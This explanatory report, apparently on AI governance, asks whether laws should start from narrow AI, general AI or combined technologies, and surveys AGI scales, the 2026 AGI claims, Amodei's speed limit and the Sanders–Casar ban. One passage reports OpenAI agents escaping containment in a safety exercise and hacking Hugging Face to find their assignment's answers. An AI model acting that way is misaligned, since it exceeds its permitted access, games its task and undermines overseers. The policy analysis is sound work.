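# Narrow AI, General AI and Combined Technologies as Premises for AI Governance

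## What narrow and general AI mean, and why governance depends on the difference

Artificial intelligence (AI) is a loose term for computer systems that do work people do with their minds. It covers software that only finds tumours in medical scans, which researchers call narrow AI, as well as models that write programs, draft contracts and prove theorems. These more versatile models are harder to classify. Some of the people who build them, or sell the chips for them, now say they are artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most or all cognitive tasks.

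A legislature that wants to regulate AI has to decide whether it is regulating narrow AI, general AI or AI combined with other technologies. If its members see AI as a collection of specialised tools, they will probably write rules for the hospitals, banks and police forces that use them, and leave enforcement to the agencies that already supervise those bodies. If they expect machines that can do most mental work, such rules will seem irrelevant, and they will want to regulate the few companies that train the machines, and to do so early. Other members may worry more about a cheap drone with a camera and a small image-recognition model, which needs no general intelligence and which neither set of rules would cover. Each approach rests on a premise for governance, which is an assumption about what AI is or will become.

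### Four terms

Narrow AI, sometimes called specialised AI, is AI built or trained for one task or a small set of related tasks. Stockfish, a chess engine, is a standard example. It beats every human player but can only play chess.

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) traces the term "artificial general intelligence" to two independent origins. Mark Gubrud used it in a 1997 paper to mean systems that could replace human intelligence in nearly any operation. Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, came up with it in 2001 for the title of a book by Ben Goertzel, without knowing of Gubrud's paper. Definitions have multiplied since then, but there is no generally accepted test, and humans remain the only undisputed example of general intelligence.

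General-purpose AI is the legal and policy term for models that can do many different tasks, whether or not they match people at them. *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance*, a terminology review from the Institute for Law & AI, describes it as a central category of the European Union's AI Act. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, is a general-purpose model whether or not it counts as AGI.

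Transformative AI is defined by its effects on society, which must be comparable to those of the industrial revolution. There is no agreed example yet. A collection of narrow systems that together automated farming, freight and factory work would qualify, even though none of them could hold a conversation. A machine with the full range of human abilities would not qualify if it were too expensive for anyone to run.

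### How one model comes to do many tasks

Large language models have blurred the line between narrow and general AI. A language model is a neural network, in effect a very long calculation with adjustable numbers, called parameters, that are set during training. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, has 175 billion parameters.

Developers start with an enormous quantity of text and cut it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model takes in a run of tokens and puts out a probability for every token that might come next. Training then penalises the model according to how little probability it gave to the token that really did come next. Over a whole text, the penalty, or loss, is

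loss = −Σ log p(token | all the tokens before it)

so a confident correct guess costs almost nothing and a confident wrong one costs a great deal. An algorithm works out, for each parameter, which small change would lower the loss, makes the change, and repeats the procedure over hundreds of billions of tokens or more.

A language model picks up skills from the text it learns to predict, without being given a list of them. Predicting the word after "The capital of Peru is" takes a stored fact, predicting the last line of a worked sum is easier for a system that can add, and predicting the English version of a French sentence is easier for one that can translate. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, makes this point to Musser (2026) in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*. A language model trains on one specific task, just as a chess engine does, but predicting text requires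 grammar and a good deal of knowledge about the world. He suggests that language is "AGI-complete", meaning that a system which masters it gains a much broader capacity. Joscha Bach, of the California Institute for Machine Consciousness, is unimpressed by this kind of training. He tells Musser that a truly intelligent system would be far more compact, would have read much less than a person, and would still learn and reason better.

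GPT-3 had only this first stage of training when OpenAI released it. Developers now also train models on instructions paired with good answers and on people's ratings of the models' replies. They give the models mathematics and programming problems whose answers a computer can check, let them write out long chains of intermediate steps, and reinforce the chains that end in a correct answer. Finally, they connect the models to tools such as a search engine or a computer's mouse and keyboard.

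For a legislator, the important difference between narrow and general AI is who picks the task. Stockfish takes a chess position and returns a move, and users cannot ask it for anything else. A user of GPT-3 could type two or three examples of a task into the prompt and get a passable attempt at the next one, with no retraining. The developer of such a model cannot list its uses in advance because users invent them.

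### What the word "general" runs together

People who agree about what ChatGPT can do still classify it differently. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) lists it with Siri and Alexa as narrow AI, while noting that some observers think current models have passed that level. Agüera y Arcas and the computer scientist Peter Norvig declared in a 2023 essay that the language models of the day were already AGI. Much of this disagreement comes from using one word for several properties.

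Breadth is the range of tasks a system can handle, regardless of how well it does them. Musser gives the example of pocket calculators, which are superhuman but narrow, and the first large language models, which were general but barely articulate. Many people who say "AGI" now combine breadth with skill and mean a machine that outperforms everyone.

Reliability differs from ability. It is how consistently a system succeeds over repeated attempts and small changes in the input. A model that solves a problem on every second try has the ability in some sense, but a hospital could not rely on it. The Chinese business site 虎嗅网 (Huxiu) reports in *GPT-6能力显著提升但业界仍未就AGI达成共识* (2026) that GPT-6 Astra can work alone for 12 hours if a 50% success rate is good enough, but for only 70 minutes if the user wants 80%.

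Definitions of AGI conflict over whether it must be autonomous, meaning able to act without a person directing it. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ...". Aguirre, in *Keep the Future Human* (2023), reserves full AGI for systems that perform roughly all human intellectual tasks autonomously, at expert level or better. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, in *Levels of AGI* (2023), leave autonomy out of the definition and rate it on a separate scale, which runs from no AI, through AI as a tool, consultant, collaborator and expert, to AI as an independent agent. In their account, greater ability makes more autonomy possible but does not require it. For example, a clinic can use a very capable model only as an adviser, with a doctor approving every suggestion, while a trading firm can let a much weaker program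 act without supervision.

General AI can also be defined by the ability to learn new tasks. In 2015, the roboticist and AI researcher Murray Shanahan defined AGI as AI that can learn as broad a range of tasks as a person can. Language models have this ability in a limited form. They pick up a pattern from examples in the prompt, but their parameters do not change, so what they learned is lost when the conversation ends unless other software has saved it as text.

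### Two attempts at a scale

Morris and colleagues, a team from Google DeepMind, wanted to replace the yes-or-no question about AGI with a grid. Its columns are breadth and its rows are performance. These are their placements as of 2023:

| Level | Threshold | Narrow | General |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emerging | Equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better | Simple rule-based systems | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
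| Competent | 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa, Watson | Not yet achieved |
| Expert | 90th percentile | Grammarly, Dall-E 2 | Not yet achieved |
| Exceptional (at first "Virtuoso") | 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | Not yet achieved |
| Superhuman | Better than all people | AlphaFold, Stockfish | Not yet achieved (superintelligence) |

The percentiles refer to people who have the relevant skill, so a model's English prose is compared with that of fluent, literate adults. A general system is rated at the level it reaches on most tasks, even if it does better on a few. In September 2023 the team judged ChatGPT Competent at short essays and simple coding but only Emerging at most other tasks, including mathematics and factual accuracy, so it rated ChatGPT Emerging AGI overall. To count as general, a system also needs metacognitive abilities, such as learning new skills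 and knowing when to ask for help. Physical skills add to a system's generality, but the team does not require them.

The grid's makers acknowledge a central gap. They do not specify which tasks make up generality or what share of them a system must pass, though they guess that the share is very high but below 100%. The review *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports another objection, that the grid treats breadth as a binary property. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, instead grade breadth in levels, one of which is competence across most human cognitive domains.

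Burnell and colleagues, including Legg and Morris, returned to the measurement problem in March 2026. They name ten cognitive faculties, from perception to social cognition, and propose giving AI systems and a representative sample of adults the same unpublished tests. For each faculty, they would report the percentage of adults each system beats. The profiles in their paper are hypothetical. They would test the whole system, including its tools, and they concede the awkward result that adding a tool can make a system count as more intelligent, as if a person became more intelligent when handed a calculator.

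*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) proposes a numerical score for AGI, which it defines as AI that matches or exceeds a well-educated adult in its range of mental abilities and its skill at each of them. The list of abilities comes from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory of human intelligence, which nearly all major clinical intelligence tests now draw on. Each of ten broad abilities counts for 10 percentage points, divided among narrower skills. Within long-term memory storage, for instance, linking unrelated items earns up to 4 points, remembering stories and events up to 3, and exact recall up to 3. The AGI score is the sum, and 100% means AGI.

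| Ability (maximum 10%) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

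A gain of thirty points in about two years is fast, but it was uneven. GPT-5 has full marks for mathematics and none for storing new memories. The total is a simple sum, so strength in one area makes up for weakness in another. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a system scoring 90% overall but zero for memory storage would have a kind of amnesia. They would prefer people to publish the full profile of scores. They also describe workarounds that make a model look more general than it is. For example, a programmer can paste an entire codebase into each request, so that the model's large working memory hides its lack of long-term memory.

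The equal weights are a choice, as the team admits, and different weights would give different totals. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), an audit of AGI definitions, questions whether a test designed for people measures the same property when a machine takes it, a concern that no reweighting can fix.

### A chess engine, GPT-3 and GPT-6 Astra on the two scales

Stockfish, a chess engine, is at the highest performance level on the grid, Superhuman Narrow AI, but it would get roughly zero on the AGI score because it cannot read the questions.

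Neither team rated GPT-3, but it belongs in the general column, no higher than Emerging, because ChatGPT, a more capable successor, was still rated only Emerging three years later. GPT-3's AGI score would presumably fall below GPT-4's 27%, because GPT-4 scored zero for images and sound, which GPT-3 couldn't handle either, and GPT-3 was weaker at most of the remaining abilities.

GPT-6 Astra is harder to place on the grid, and both sets of published ratings cover only earlier models. OpenAI reports that it scored 97.6% on the top tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, and 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests whether a model can operate an ordinary computer. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) collects these results. The mathematics score would put the model above nearly all skilled adults, and the computer tasks are the kind office staff do all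 day. Astra is clearly above Emerging, but rating it Competent, Expert or higher would require a task list, which the grid lacks.

Memory would be the open question in Astra's AGI score. Huxiu reports that Astra invented its own notation for unfamiliar environments, but discarded it after use and could not reuse it in later tasks. A model that still scored zero on memory storage would reach only 90% with perfect marks in the other nine abilities.

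### The claims of September 2026

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Within days, Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, declared that "AGI has arrived" (Revell, 2026, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*). OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, was slightly more cautious in *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment* (Thompson, 2026). He said that people might eventually look back on this period as the time when AGI was created, potentially with Astra, and added, "For me personally, I do think we're there."

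Both men had a commercial interest in the claim. TechSpot, in *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs* (2026), pointed out that Huang had made the same announcement earlier in the year, that time based on the popularity of AI agents. The commercial interest does not make the claim false, but it is a reason to ask what would count as evidence for it.

The AGI Society, a body of researchers with its own conference and journal on the subject, asked that question in its reply of 10 September. It observed that neither man had named a definition, test or threshold, and that "There is no generally accepted empirical test for AGI." It reviewed candidate tests, from Turing's imitation game to a list of ten tasks by Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage, who would take success at eight as strong evidence of generality. The Society also argued that what two systems achieve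 together is not necessarily something either can do alone, a difficulty that regulators will meet again. Its example was a proposed solution, which OpenAI disclosed within days of the two statements, to a famous problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. By OpenAI's account, a stronger internal model generated the proposed proof, and Astra then formalised and verified it. The Society noted that the proof was still subject to independent scrutiny.

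The field's pioneers disagree about whether AGI already exists. "We got AGI when we started to have language," Agüera y Arcas tells Musser. Goertzel, who has used Astra, says it only does faster what he could do himself and lacks a creative spark. Musser concludes that by some older definitions AGI arrived several years ago, while by others current systems still lack essential faculties.

OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft once attached legal consequences to the arrival of AGI, and Hendrycks and colleagues cite a report that the two companies set the threshold at $100 billion in profit. According to Huxiu, a fixed term has since replaced the AGI trigger, and when a reporter asked Brockman whether OpenAI was formally announcing AGI, he said AGI was now more of a mission-level, spiritual concept.

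### Why the distinction is a premise

A statute is harder to change than a contract between two companies, and its definitions set both the scope of the law and the powers of the agency that enforces it. *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance* adds that courts in many jurisdictions read a legal term in its ordinary meaning, which may differ from what experts meant by it.

Whether legislators think of AI as narrow or general determines what they regulate. A legislator who thinks of AI as specialised tools will regulate uses, such as a diagnosis or a loan decision, and will hold the hospital or the bank responsible. One who thinks of it as general will regulate the model and its developer, because no list of its uses could be complete.

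When to inspect an AI system depends on which risk the inspection is meant to address. An inspector can examine a loan-scoring program when a bank starts to use it, but that may be too late for a system that could deceive the people running it. Morris and colleagues similarly tie risks to their levels of AI. For narrow systems, and for general ones below the Expert level, they expect most harm to come from how people use the AI. They associate Expert AGI with job displacement across many industries, and the two levels above it with most of the extreme risks.

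The premise behind a law also determines who regulates. Medical and financial authorities know hospitals and banks well, but few of them could analyze a frontier model, so a law about general AI tends to need a new body with technical staff and access to AI laboratories. Responsibility for a combined technology, such as a drone with image recognition, is split between the aviation authority and whichever body controls arms.

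A poorly chosen definition can weaken a law. In the 1990s the United States restricted exports of "high-performance computers", which the rules at first defined as machines capable of 195 million theoretical operations per second. As computers got faster, officials had to revise the figure six times within a decade, and the controls still grew steadily less effective. *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance* calls this problem governance misspecification, meaning that the legal term no longer matches what the law was meant to govern.

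Lawmakers can avoid the dispute over how to define AGI by leaving the term out of the law. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) recommends tying policy to specific dangerous capabilities (sophisticated cyberattack, expert-level virology and fully autonomous AI research) rather than to an unspecified AGI threshold. This approach still depends on whether regulators see AI as narrow or general, because a regulator who thinks of AI as single-purpose tools has no reason to test a writing assistant for virology.

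There are three competing positions on what premise AI governance should start from. The general-AI position is that governments should plan for systems that match or exceed people at most cognitive work, and therefore regulate the most capable models and their developers before such systems arrive. The applications position is that AI causes harm through particular uses, so the law should govern those uses, mainly through the regulators who already know them. The combined-technology position is that specialised AI joined to robots, sensors and other hardware is enough to radically change work and war, so governments should prepare for those combinations without waiting for general AI.

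## The case for planning around general AI

The argument for planning around general AI starts with how widely one model can be used. A hospital, a bank and a software company may all rent the same language model. If a cleverly worded request can get around the model's safety rules, all three are exposed at once, and none of them can fix it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Dario Amodei (2026) points out that whether someone can use a model for a cyberattack or a biological weapon depends on the safeguards its developer builds and tests. Amodei runs Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. He thinks the risk of losing control of a model also depends on the developer, on how carefully it trained the model and how well it can see what is happening inside. A regulator who wants to reduce these risks therefore has to deal with the developer.

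Regulators who work sector by sector would see only parts of a general AI system. A medical regulator can test how well a model reads scans and a banking regulator can test its loan decisions, and both can approve it without anyone testing whether it can break into a computer network. Some harms also fall outside every sector. In an incident that became public in July 2026, more than a thousand of OpenAI's AI agents (programs that pursue a task on their own) escaped containment during a safety exercise. According to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), they hacked the AI company Hugging Face to find answers to their assignment. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders says in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* that OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover the breach. The agents were not diagnosing patients or approving loans,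 and OpenAI had not sold them to anyone. Computer-crime law presumably covers the break-in, but it applies only once a break-in has happened.

The case also rests on the claim that AI improves faster than legislatures act. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, the walking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello. He writes that four years earlier models could barely write a sensible line of code, and that they now do most of the programming at the big AI developers. In July 2025 senators introduced S. 2604, a bill to prepare the military for AGI. It was referred to a committee on July 31, the last action listed by the legislation tracker BillTrack50. OpenAI released GPT-5 the following week and GPT-6 Astra thirteen months later.

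Supporters therefore conclude that the rules must be ready before the systems are. Legislatures usually respond to a technology only after it causes accidents, and that often works well enough, so the conclusion also depends on the premise that the first serious accident could be irreversible. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, argues for this premise in the March 2025 version of *Keep the Future Human*. He expects that once AI systems are as good at AI research as human researchers, progress will be rapid and lead to much more powerful systems, which people could neither understand nor predict well enough to control. He also argues that almost everyone still gets the benefits if humanity waits until it can build AGI safely, while a rushed attempt could lose everything.

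Aguirre admits that waiting would delay cures for diseases. Some people would die in the meantime, and "almost everyone" leaves them out. The argument also depends on the whole world waiting, which is one reason Amodei rejects a pause.

Not all of these steps require AGI. The claims about shared flaws and the blind spots of sector regulators already apply to general-purpose models on the market. The case for acting in advance is more speculative and depends largely on how fast AI is improving.

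### Is AI speeding up its own development?

AI progress could accelerate if AI systems help to build better AI systems, which then help to build even better ones. Researchers call this recursive self-improvement. In its full form, an AI system designs and trains its own successor with no human involvement. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* acknowledges that AI has not reached that stage, but reports, as evidence of a partial form, that the company's engineers now ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did on average from 2021 to 2025. This figure measures code output, which is only loosely connected to how fast the models improve.

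Better evidence comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models and had access to Anthropic's internal data. In November 2026 it estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'superintelligence' ban would criminalize today's AI* (2026) reports that METR attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research and development. At the faster rate, one two-year Congress would see about as much progress as four years would have brought at the old rate.

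The estimate covers tasks with a clear goal, which much human work lacks. Outsiders also cannot check the estimate properly. According to METR's report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that publishing it could speed up other developers.

Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that its internal index of AI capability had risen without speeding up significantly, although AI wrote most of the company's production code. About 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, according to Decrypt's account, *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. The Gemini 4 Argon model scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and organisational investment. In an interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of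 the lab's leaders, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains, The News International reported.

The situation at Google DeepMind may have changed in those weeks, or Kavukcuoglu may have been using the term loosely to mean any AI help with research. The October report deserves more weight because it contains measurements. It also shows that the share of code written by AI is a poor guide to the pace of progress, since AI was writing most of the code at a company that found no acceleration.

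There is good evidence that progress has accelerated at one leading company and conflicting evidence at another, but no demonstration of runaway acceleration at either. The argument about slow legislatures does not depend on runaway acceleration. Models went from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra while one bill was in committee, and that pace would be a problem for lawmakers even if progress never sped up again.

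### Aguirre's three properties

The argument so far leaves open which systems to stop. Aguirre thinks "human-level AI" is a poor target because it doesn't specify which humans or which abilities. He proposes three properties instead: autonomy, generality (which for him includes adaptability) and intelligence, meaning competence at cognitive tasks. *Keep the Future Human* locates the danger in systems that are high in all three, because that combination makes people so effective and would let machines replace them wholesale. Aguirre would stop those systems and allow all others, which he calls Tool AI.

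Most of the examples below come from *Engineering the future*, the chapter of Keep The Future Human on what to build instead. This report adds the self-driving car.

| System | Autonomy | Generality | Intelligence | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auction-bidding bot | High | Low | Low | Allowed, among the least risky |
| Small language model | Low | High | Low | Allowed, among the least risky |
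| AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program | Low | Low | High | Allowed, among the least risky |
| Expert "oracle" that only answers questions | Low | High | High | Allowed, but needs major effort to manage |
| Self-driving car | High | Low | High | Allowed, but needs major effort to manage |
| Full AGI | High | High | High | Closed off |

In March 2025 Aguirre could write that existing systems lacked at least one of three properties: capability, generality or autonomy. Some were capable but narrow, some were general but needed constant supervision, and some were autonomous but limited in scope. GPT-6 Astra does not fit that description, because it is general, very strong at mathematics and able to work alone for hours, though not reliably. It still falls short of full AGI in Aguirre's sense, which requires all three properties at or above the level of the most capable people, but it is the sort of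 near-threshold system that he says requires enormous care.

Aguirre would enforce the line in four ways. Companies would have to measure and report the computation they use to train and run AI. Governments would set hard caps on computation for training, to limit how powerful a system can become, and for operation, to limit how fast it can work. Because only a handful of companies make specialised AI chips, he thinks governments could verify the caps through the supply chain and through security features in the chips. Developers of systems with all three properties would be strictly liable for harm, so nobody would have to prove negligence, while safe harbours would protect the makers of more limited systems. The most capable systems would need extensive guarantees of safety and controllability before anyone developed or deployed them, and specialised ones would face lighter oversight.

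The liability rule is clever because it gives a company a reason to leave one property out, but autonomy is easy to put back. A programmer can take an expert system that only answers questions and write a short program that feeds its answers back to it as new instructions. This moves the combination from the fourth row of the table to somewhere near the last without changing the model.

Aguirre would allow several components, none of them close to AGI, to be combined into a highly general and highly capable system, provided that it is "strictly controllable". He would require people to make the important decisions and a guarantee to limit what the system can do wherever it acts by itself. The guarantee would give a numerical probability of failure and a reason to believe it, as engineers already do for other safety-critical equipment. The strongest reason would be a mathematical proof, for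 instance that a person can always shut the system down. When Aguirre wrote, such proofs worked only for fairly short programs and simple properties, so the exception covered systems that engineers did not yet know how to build.

He considers Tool AI dangerous too, but its dangers differ from those of general AI in the way a chainsaw's differ from a pet tiger's. A capable tool could give a malicious person the equivalent of a loyal team of chemists, impersonate people at scale, displace workers, or manipulate its users with content tailored to each of them. His remedies include strong restrictions on publicly releasing powerful models and some form of universal basic income or assets. He favors the restrictions because users can remove the safeguards from a model they have downloaded.

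Aguirre's answer to whether such tools are manageable is "a clear...maybe", provided they stay comparable in power to the most advanced systems of early 2025. Companies now sell considerably stronger models, so his cautious reassurance no longer applies to them.

### Amodei's speed limit

Amodei wants to keep building general AI, but in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) he argued that companies must improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing the risks can keep up. His plan had three steps: companies would give outside evaluators the same sort of access as employees, democratic governments would work with industry to govern the pace, and the United States would coordinate with China on safety while keeping its export controls.

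Amodei turned this into an outline for legislation at the end of November. It has five principles:

- risk assessment requirements
- testing and auditing
- evaluators embedded in the companies
- speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement
- pacing the frontier of AI

The most distinctive part is the speed limit, which would make a company that has trained a much stronger model wait 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one. Meanwhile, Anthropic has adopted a voluntary wait of 14 days, which could grow over time (The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*, 2026). It has also delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, as newsletter writer Michael Parekh notes in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (2026).

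Some of the sharpest criticism comes from people who share Amodei's worries. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the statistician Olle Häggström (2026) likens AI development to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and thinks Amodei is offering to slow to 85. Häggström optimistically supposes that six more generations of Claude separate the take-off of self-improvement from a critical level of capability. On that assumption, Anthropic's voluntary waits would total 84 days. The waits in the proposed law would total 12 to 18 months, still less than Eli Lifland (2026) calls for in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*.

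Lifland, of the AI Futures Project, believes that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. The United States is nowhere near that far ahead of China, so he wants to pause immediately, partly as a signal to Beijing, and then try to negotiate an international slowdown. Amodei considers a pause both infeasible and undesirable, because he does not want authoritarian states to build the technology first and believes that companies can build it safely. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts that companies can do this safely more than he argues for it. Amodei's plan depends on that belief. A speed limit may give researchers enough time if safety research is a year or two from success, but waiting a few months per model will not help much if success is decades away.

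### The Sanders–Casar ban

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September 2026, the day OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, and unveiled the bill itself on 23 September. It would permanently ban superintelligence and pause the development of advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Advanced systems would then need federal approval before deployment, as Joey Cappelletti (2026) reports in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*.

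In their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, sponsors Sanders and Casar say that people who broke the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years, which they compare to the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face what they call the "corporate death penalty". The new agency would monitor frontier systems throughout their lifecycle and supervise the destruction of any superintelligence.

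The bill also covers systems that are not superintelligent. It defines a "superintelligence precursor characteristic" as one that "could lead to" superintelligence, lists six, and would bar anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with even one. The first, Reason reports, is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development, and another concerns getting around restrictions to hack into computers. Amodei would make a company wait before using a new model for AI research, whereas the bill would ban the model for being able to do that work.

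Several employees of AI companies endorsed the bill, including Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI. Cappelletti thinks it is unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress, and President Trump has resisted calls for more oversight. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Billy Perrigo, 2026) describes other legislative efforts in the United States and Britain. *'Civilizational extinction risk'* (Alina Maria Stan, 2026) reports that Representative Ro Khanna plans a narrower American bill that would bar self-improving AI until federal safeguards exist. Casar has also moved in this direction, saying in November that a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement would be an important priority for the next Congress. He and Amodei both want to restrain AI that builds AI, though they disagree about nearly everything else.

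### Can a law define its target?

Some critics think AGI is an incoherent idea, so a law about it would have no subject. A more practical objection is that a company needs to know whether it is breaking the law. Legislators have at least written definitions, though the two described here don't specify what an inspector should measure. S. 2604 defines AGI as systems with the potential to match or exceed human intelligence across most cognitive tasks, and separates it from narrow AI. According to Legisletter's *S. 2938*, another Senate bill from 2025 concerns systems that can operate autonomously for long periods, match people across most domains and potentially modify themselves to escape control.

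The Sanders–Casar bill shows that the scope of a definition can depend on a single verb. The September summary covered any system able to "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, which is close to an ordinary definition of AGI and arguably fits GPT-6 Astra. According to Cappelletti, the bill itself covers a system that "exceeds" human cognitive ability, or one capable of planning and carrying out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. Aguirre's three properties help by giving regulators separate things to assess, but he still sets the level of full AGI by comparison with top human capability, which leaves open which humans and which abilities to use.

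Supporters have a better reply, which is to regulate something other than AGI. Aguirre's caps apply to computation, which people can count. Amodei's waiting period applies to an action, and an evaluator inside the company could check the logs to see whether staff had used the new model for AI research within the first 60 days. This rule would need definitions too. For example, it would have to specify whether a model has worked on its successor if it repairs a bug in software that engineers later use for training. But courts and regulators routinely handle questions of that size. The objection seriously weakens the case for a ban that depends on human-level ability, but it weakens the case for a limit on the speed of development much less.

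### Would a ban catch today's systems?

Reason, a libertarian magazine, criticizes the bill by quoting its sponsors, who said in their press release that today's models can hack into computers by getting around restrictions and "can automate research to build smarter AI". The bill lists both abilities as precursor traits, so by the sponsors' description it would outlaw systems that the leading companies have already built. Lawyers could argue about whether METR's doubling amounts to "greatly" accelerating research, but the word "automate" has no such qualifier. The criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones. Because the bill forbids possession, it could apply to a university that had only downloaded a capable model.

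Sanders and Casar might answer that this is the purpose. They think companies have already lost control of some of their systems, and they can cite the OpenAI incident as an example. That answer works for the temporary pause, which is meant to stop current development, but not for the list of precursors, because a trait that "could lead to" superintelligence may also be what makes a model useful for finding security flaws or running experiments.

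The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of the AI companies, would accept part of the bill. In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (Marcus, 2026), he supports an AI agency and thinks a temporary pause may be necessary, perhaps for years, but opposes a permanent ban by one country acting alone. Reason is right about the text as drafted. A narrower bill could avoid the problem by setting a measurable degree of automation, or by regulating the use of a model in AI research while leaving the model itself legal.

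### Would the leading companies benefit?

Eva Terry (2026) writes in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that Amodei's proposals have had a chilly reception outside Anthropic. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, dismissed the November outline as "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes the rules to suit itself. The suspicion is reasonable, because large companies can afford auditors and embedded evaluators more easily than small ones can, and a rule that slows everyone down tends to keep the leading companies ahead. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Dave Karpf (2026) observed in September that Anthropic was winning the race it proposed to slow, while preparing to sell shares and telling investors of a potential market of $30 trillion. Anthropic's share price rose about 8% in early trading when it announced its voluntary measures in November, so investors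 evidently did not expect the measures to hurt the company.

Amodei answers that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for the sake of safety, and that it has bound itself first, though two weeks is a small sacrifice. A stronger reply is that the objection concerns who writes the rules, and Karpf himself uses it to argue for more regulation. He agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but he objects to letting the industry police itself. The objection also does not apply to every version of the general-AI position. The Sanders–Casar bill would burden the leading companies most. Aguirre wants public and nonprofit developers and lighter oversight for less powerful systems, which would give smaller firms some protection. A legislature worried about regulatory capture could adopt Amodei's waiting period, let an independent agency set its length,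 and apply it only to the few companies with the most advanced models.

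## The case for regulating specific applications

People who favor regulating specific applications would, unlike Amodei and Aguirre, mostly leave the developers of AI models alone. They argue that "general intelligence" is too confused an idea to base a law on, and that each sector's regulators know best what can go wrong there. They also make empirical claims about what AI cannot do, which have held up less well than their other arguments.

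### The limits of machine learning in 2020

In *Governing AI*, Zysman and Nitzberg (2020) argued that governments should make policy for narrow AI, not AGI. John Zysman is a political scientist at Berkeley, where Mark Nitzberg directs the Center for Human-Compatible AI. They set aside the risks of a future AGI, though they noted that concern about those risks was part of Nitzberg's job.

The case for regulating specific applications starts from the idea that machine learning is a form of statistical inference, in which a program learns which inputs go with which outputs and nothing deeper. On this view, the program will do badly on inputs unlike the examples it learned from. A tumour detector may find tumours better than oncologists do, but it can't have a hunch that an odd shape reflects something unusual about the patient.

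Zysman and Nitzberg traced this weakness to the lack of a general model of the world, which even a toddler has. Without one, they wrote, AI could not reason about causes. It could detect the pattern of pixels that a ball makes when it hits a cube, but could not work out that the ball moved because someone pushed it. It also could not understand emotion, which in their view requires shared experience, or exercise judgement, the ability to step back and see why something matters. A program might detect an anomaly in data but be unable to tell whether the right response was "that's odd" or "eureka!"

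They concluded that AI was useful only for problems that people had already defined narrowly. They classed even GPT-3 as narrow AI because it was still a tool, and they thought it "fanciful to legislate about something that does not yet exist".

Narrow tools could do plenty of damage. YouTube's recommendation program was designed only to keep people watching, and because more extreme videos did that well, it could lead a viewer from Donald Trump's rallies to Holocaust denial. Clearview AI sold a program that matched a stranger's photograph against more than three billion images, and over 600 law enforcement agencies adopted it with little or no scrutiny. These examples, which show that a system can affect a whole society without having general intelligence, are the most durable part of the paper.

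The weak step in the argument is the inference that a tool must be narrow. Zysman and Nitzberg were right that GPT-3 was nothing like a human mind, but people kept finding new uses for it, so a regulator could not have treated it like a tumour detector, which has one use.

### Which of the limits have held

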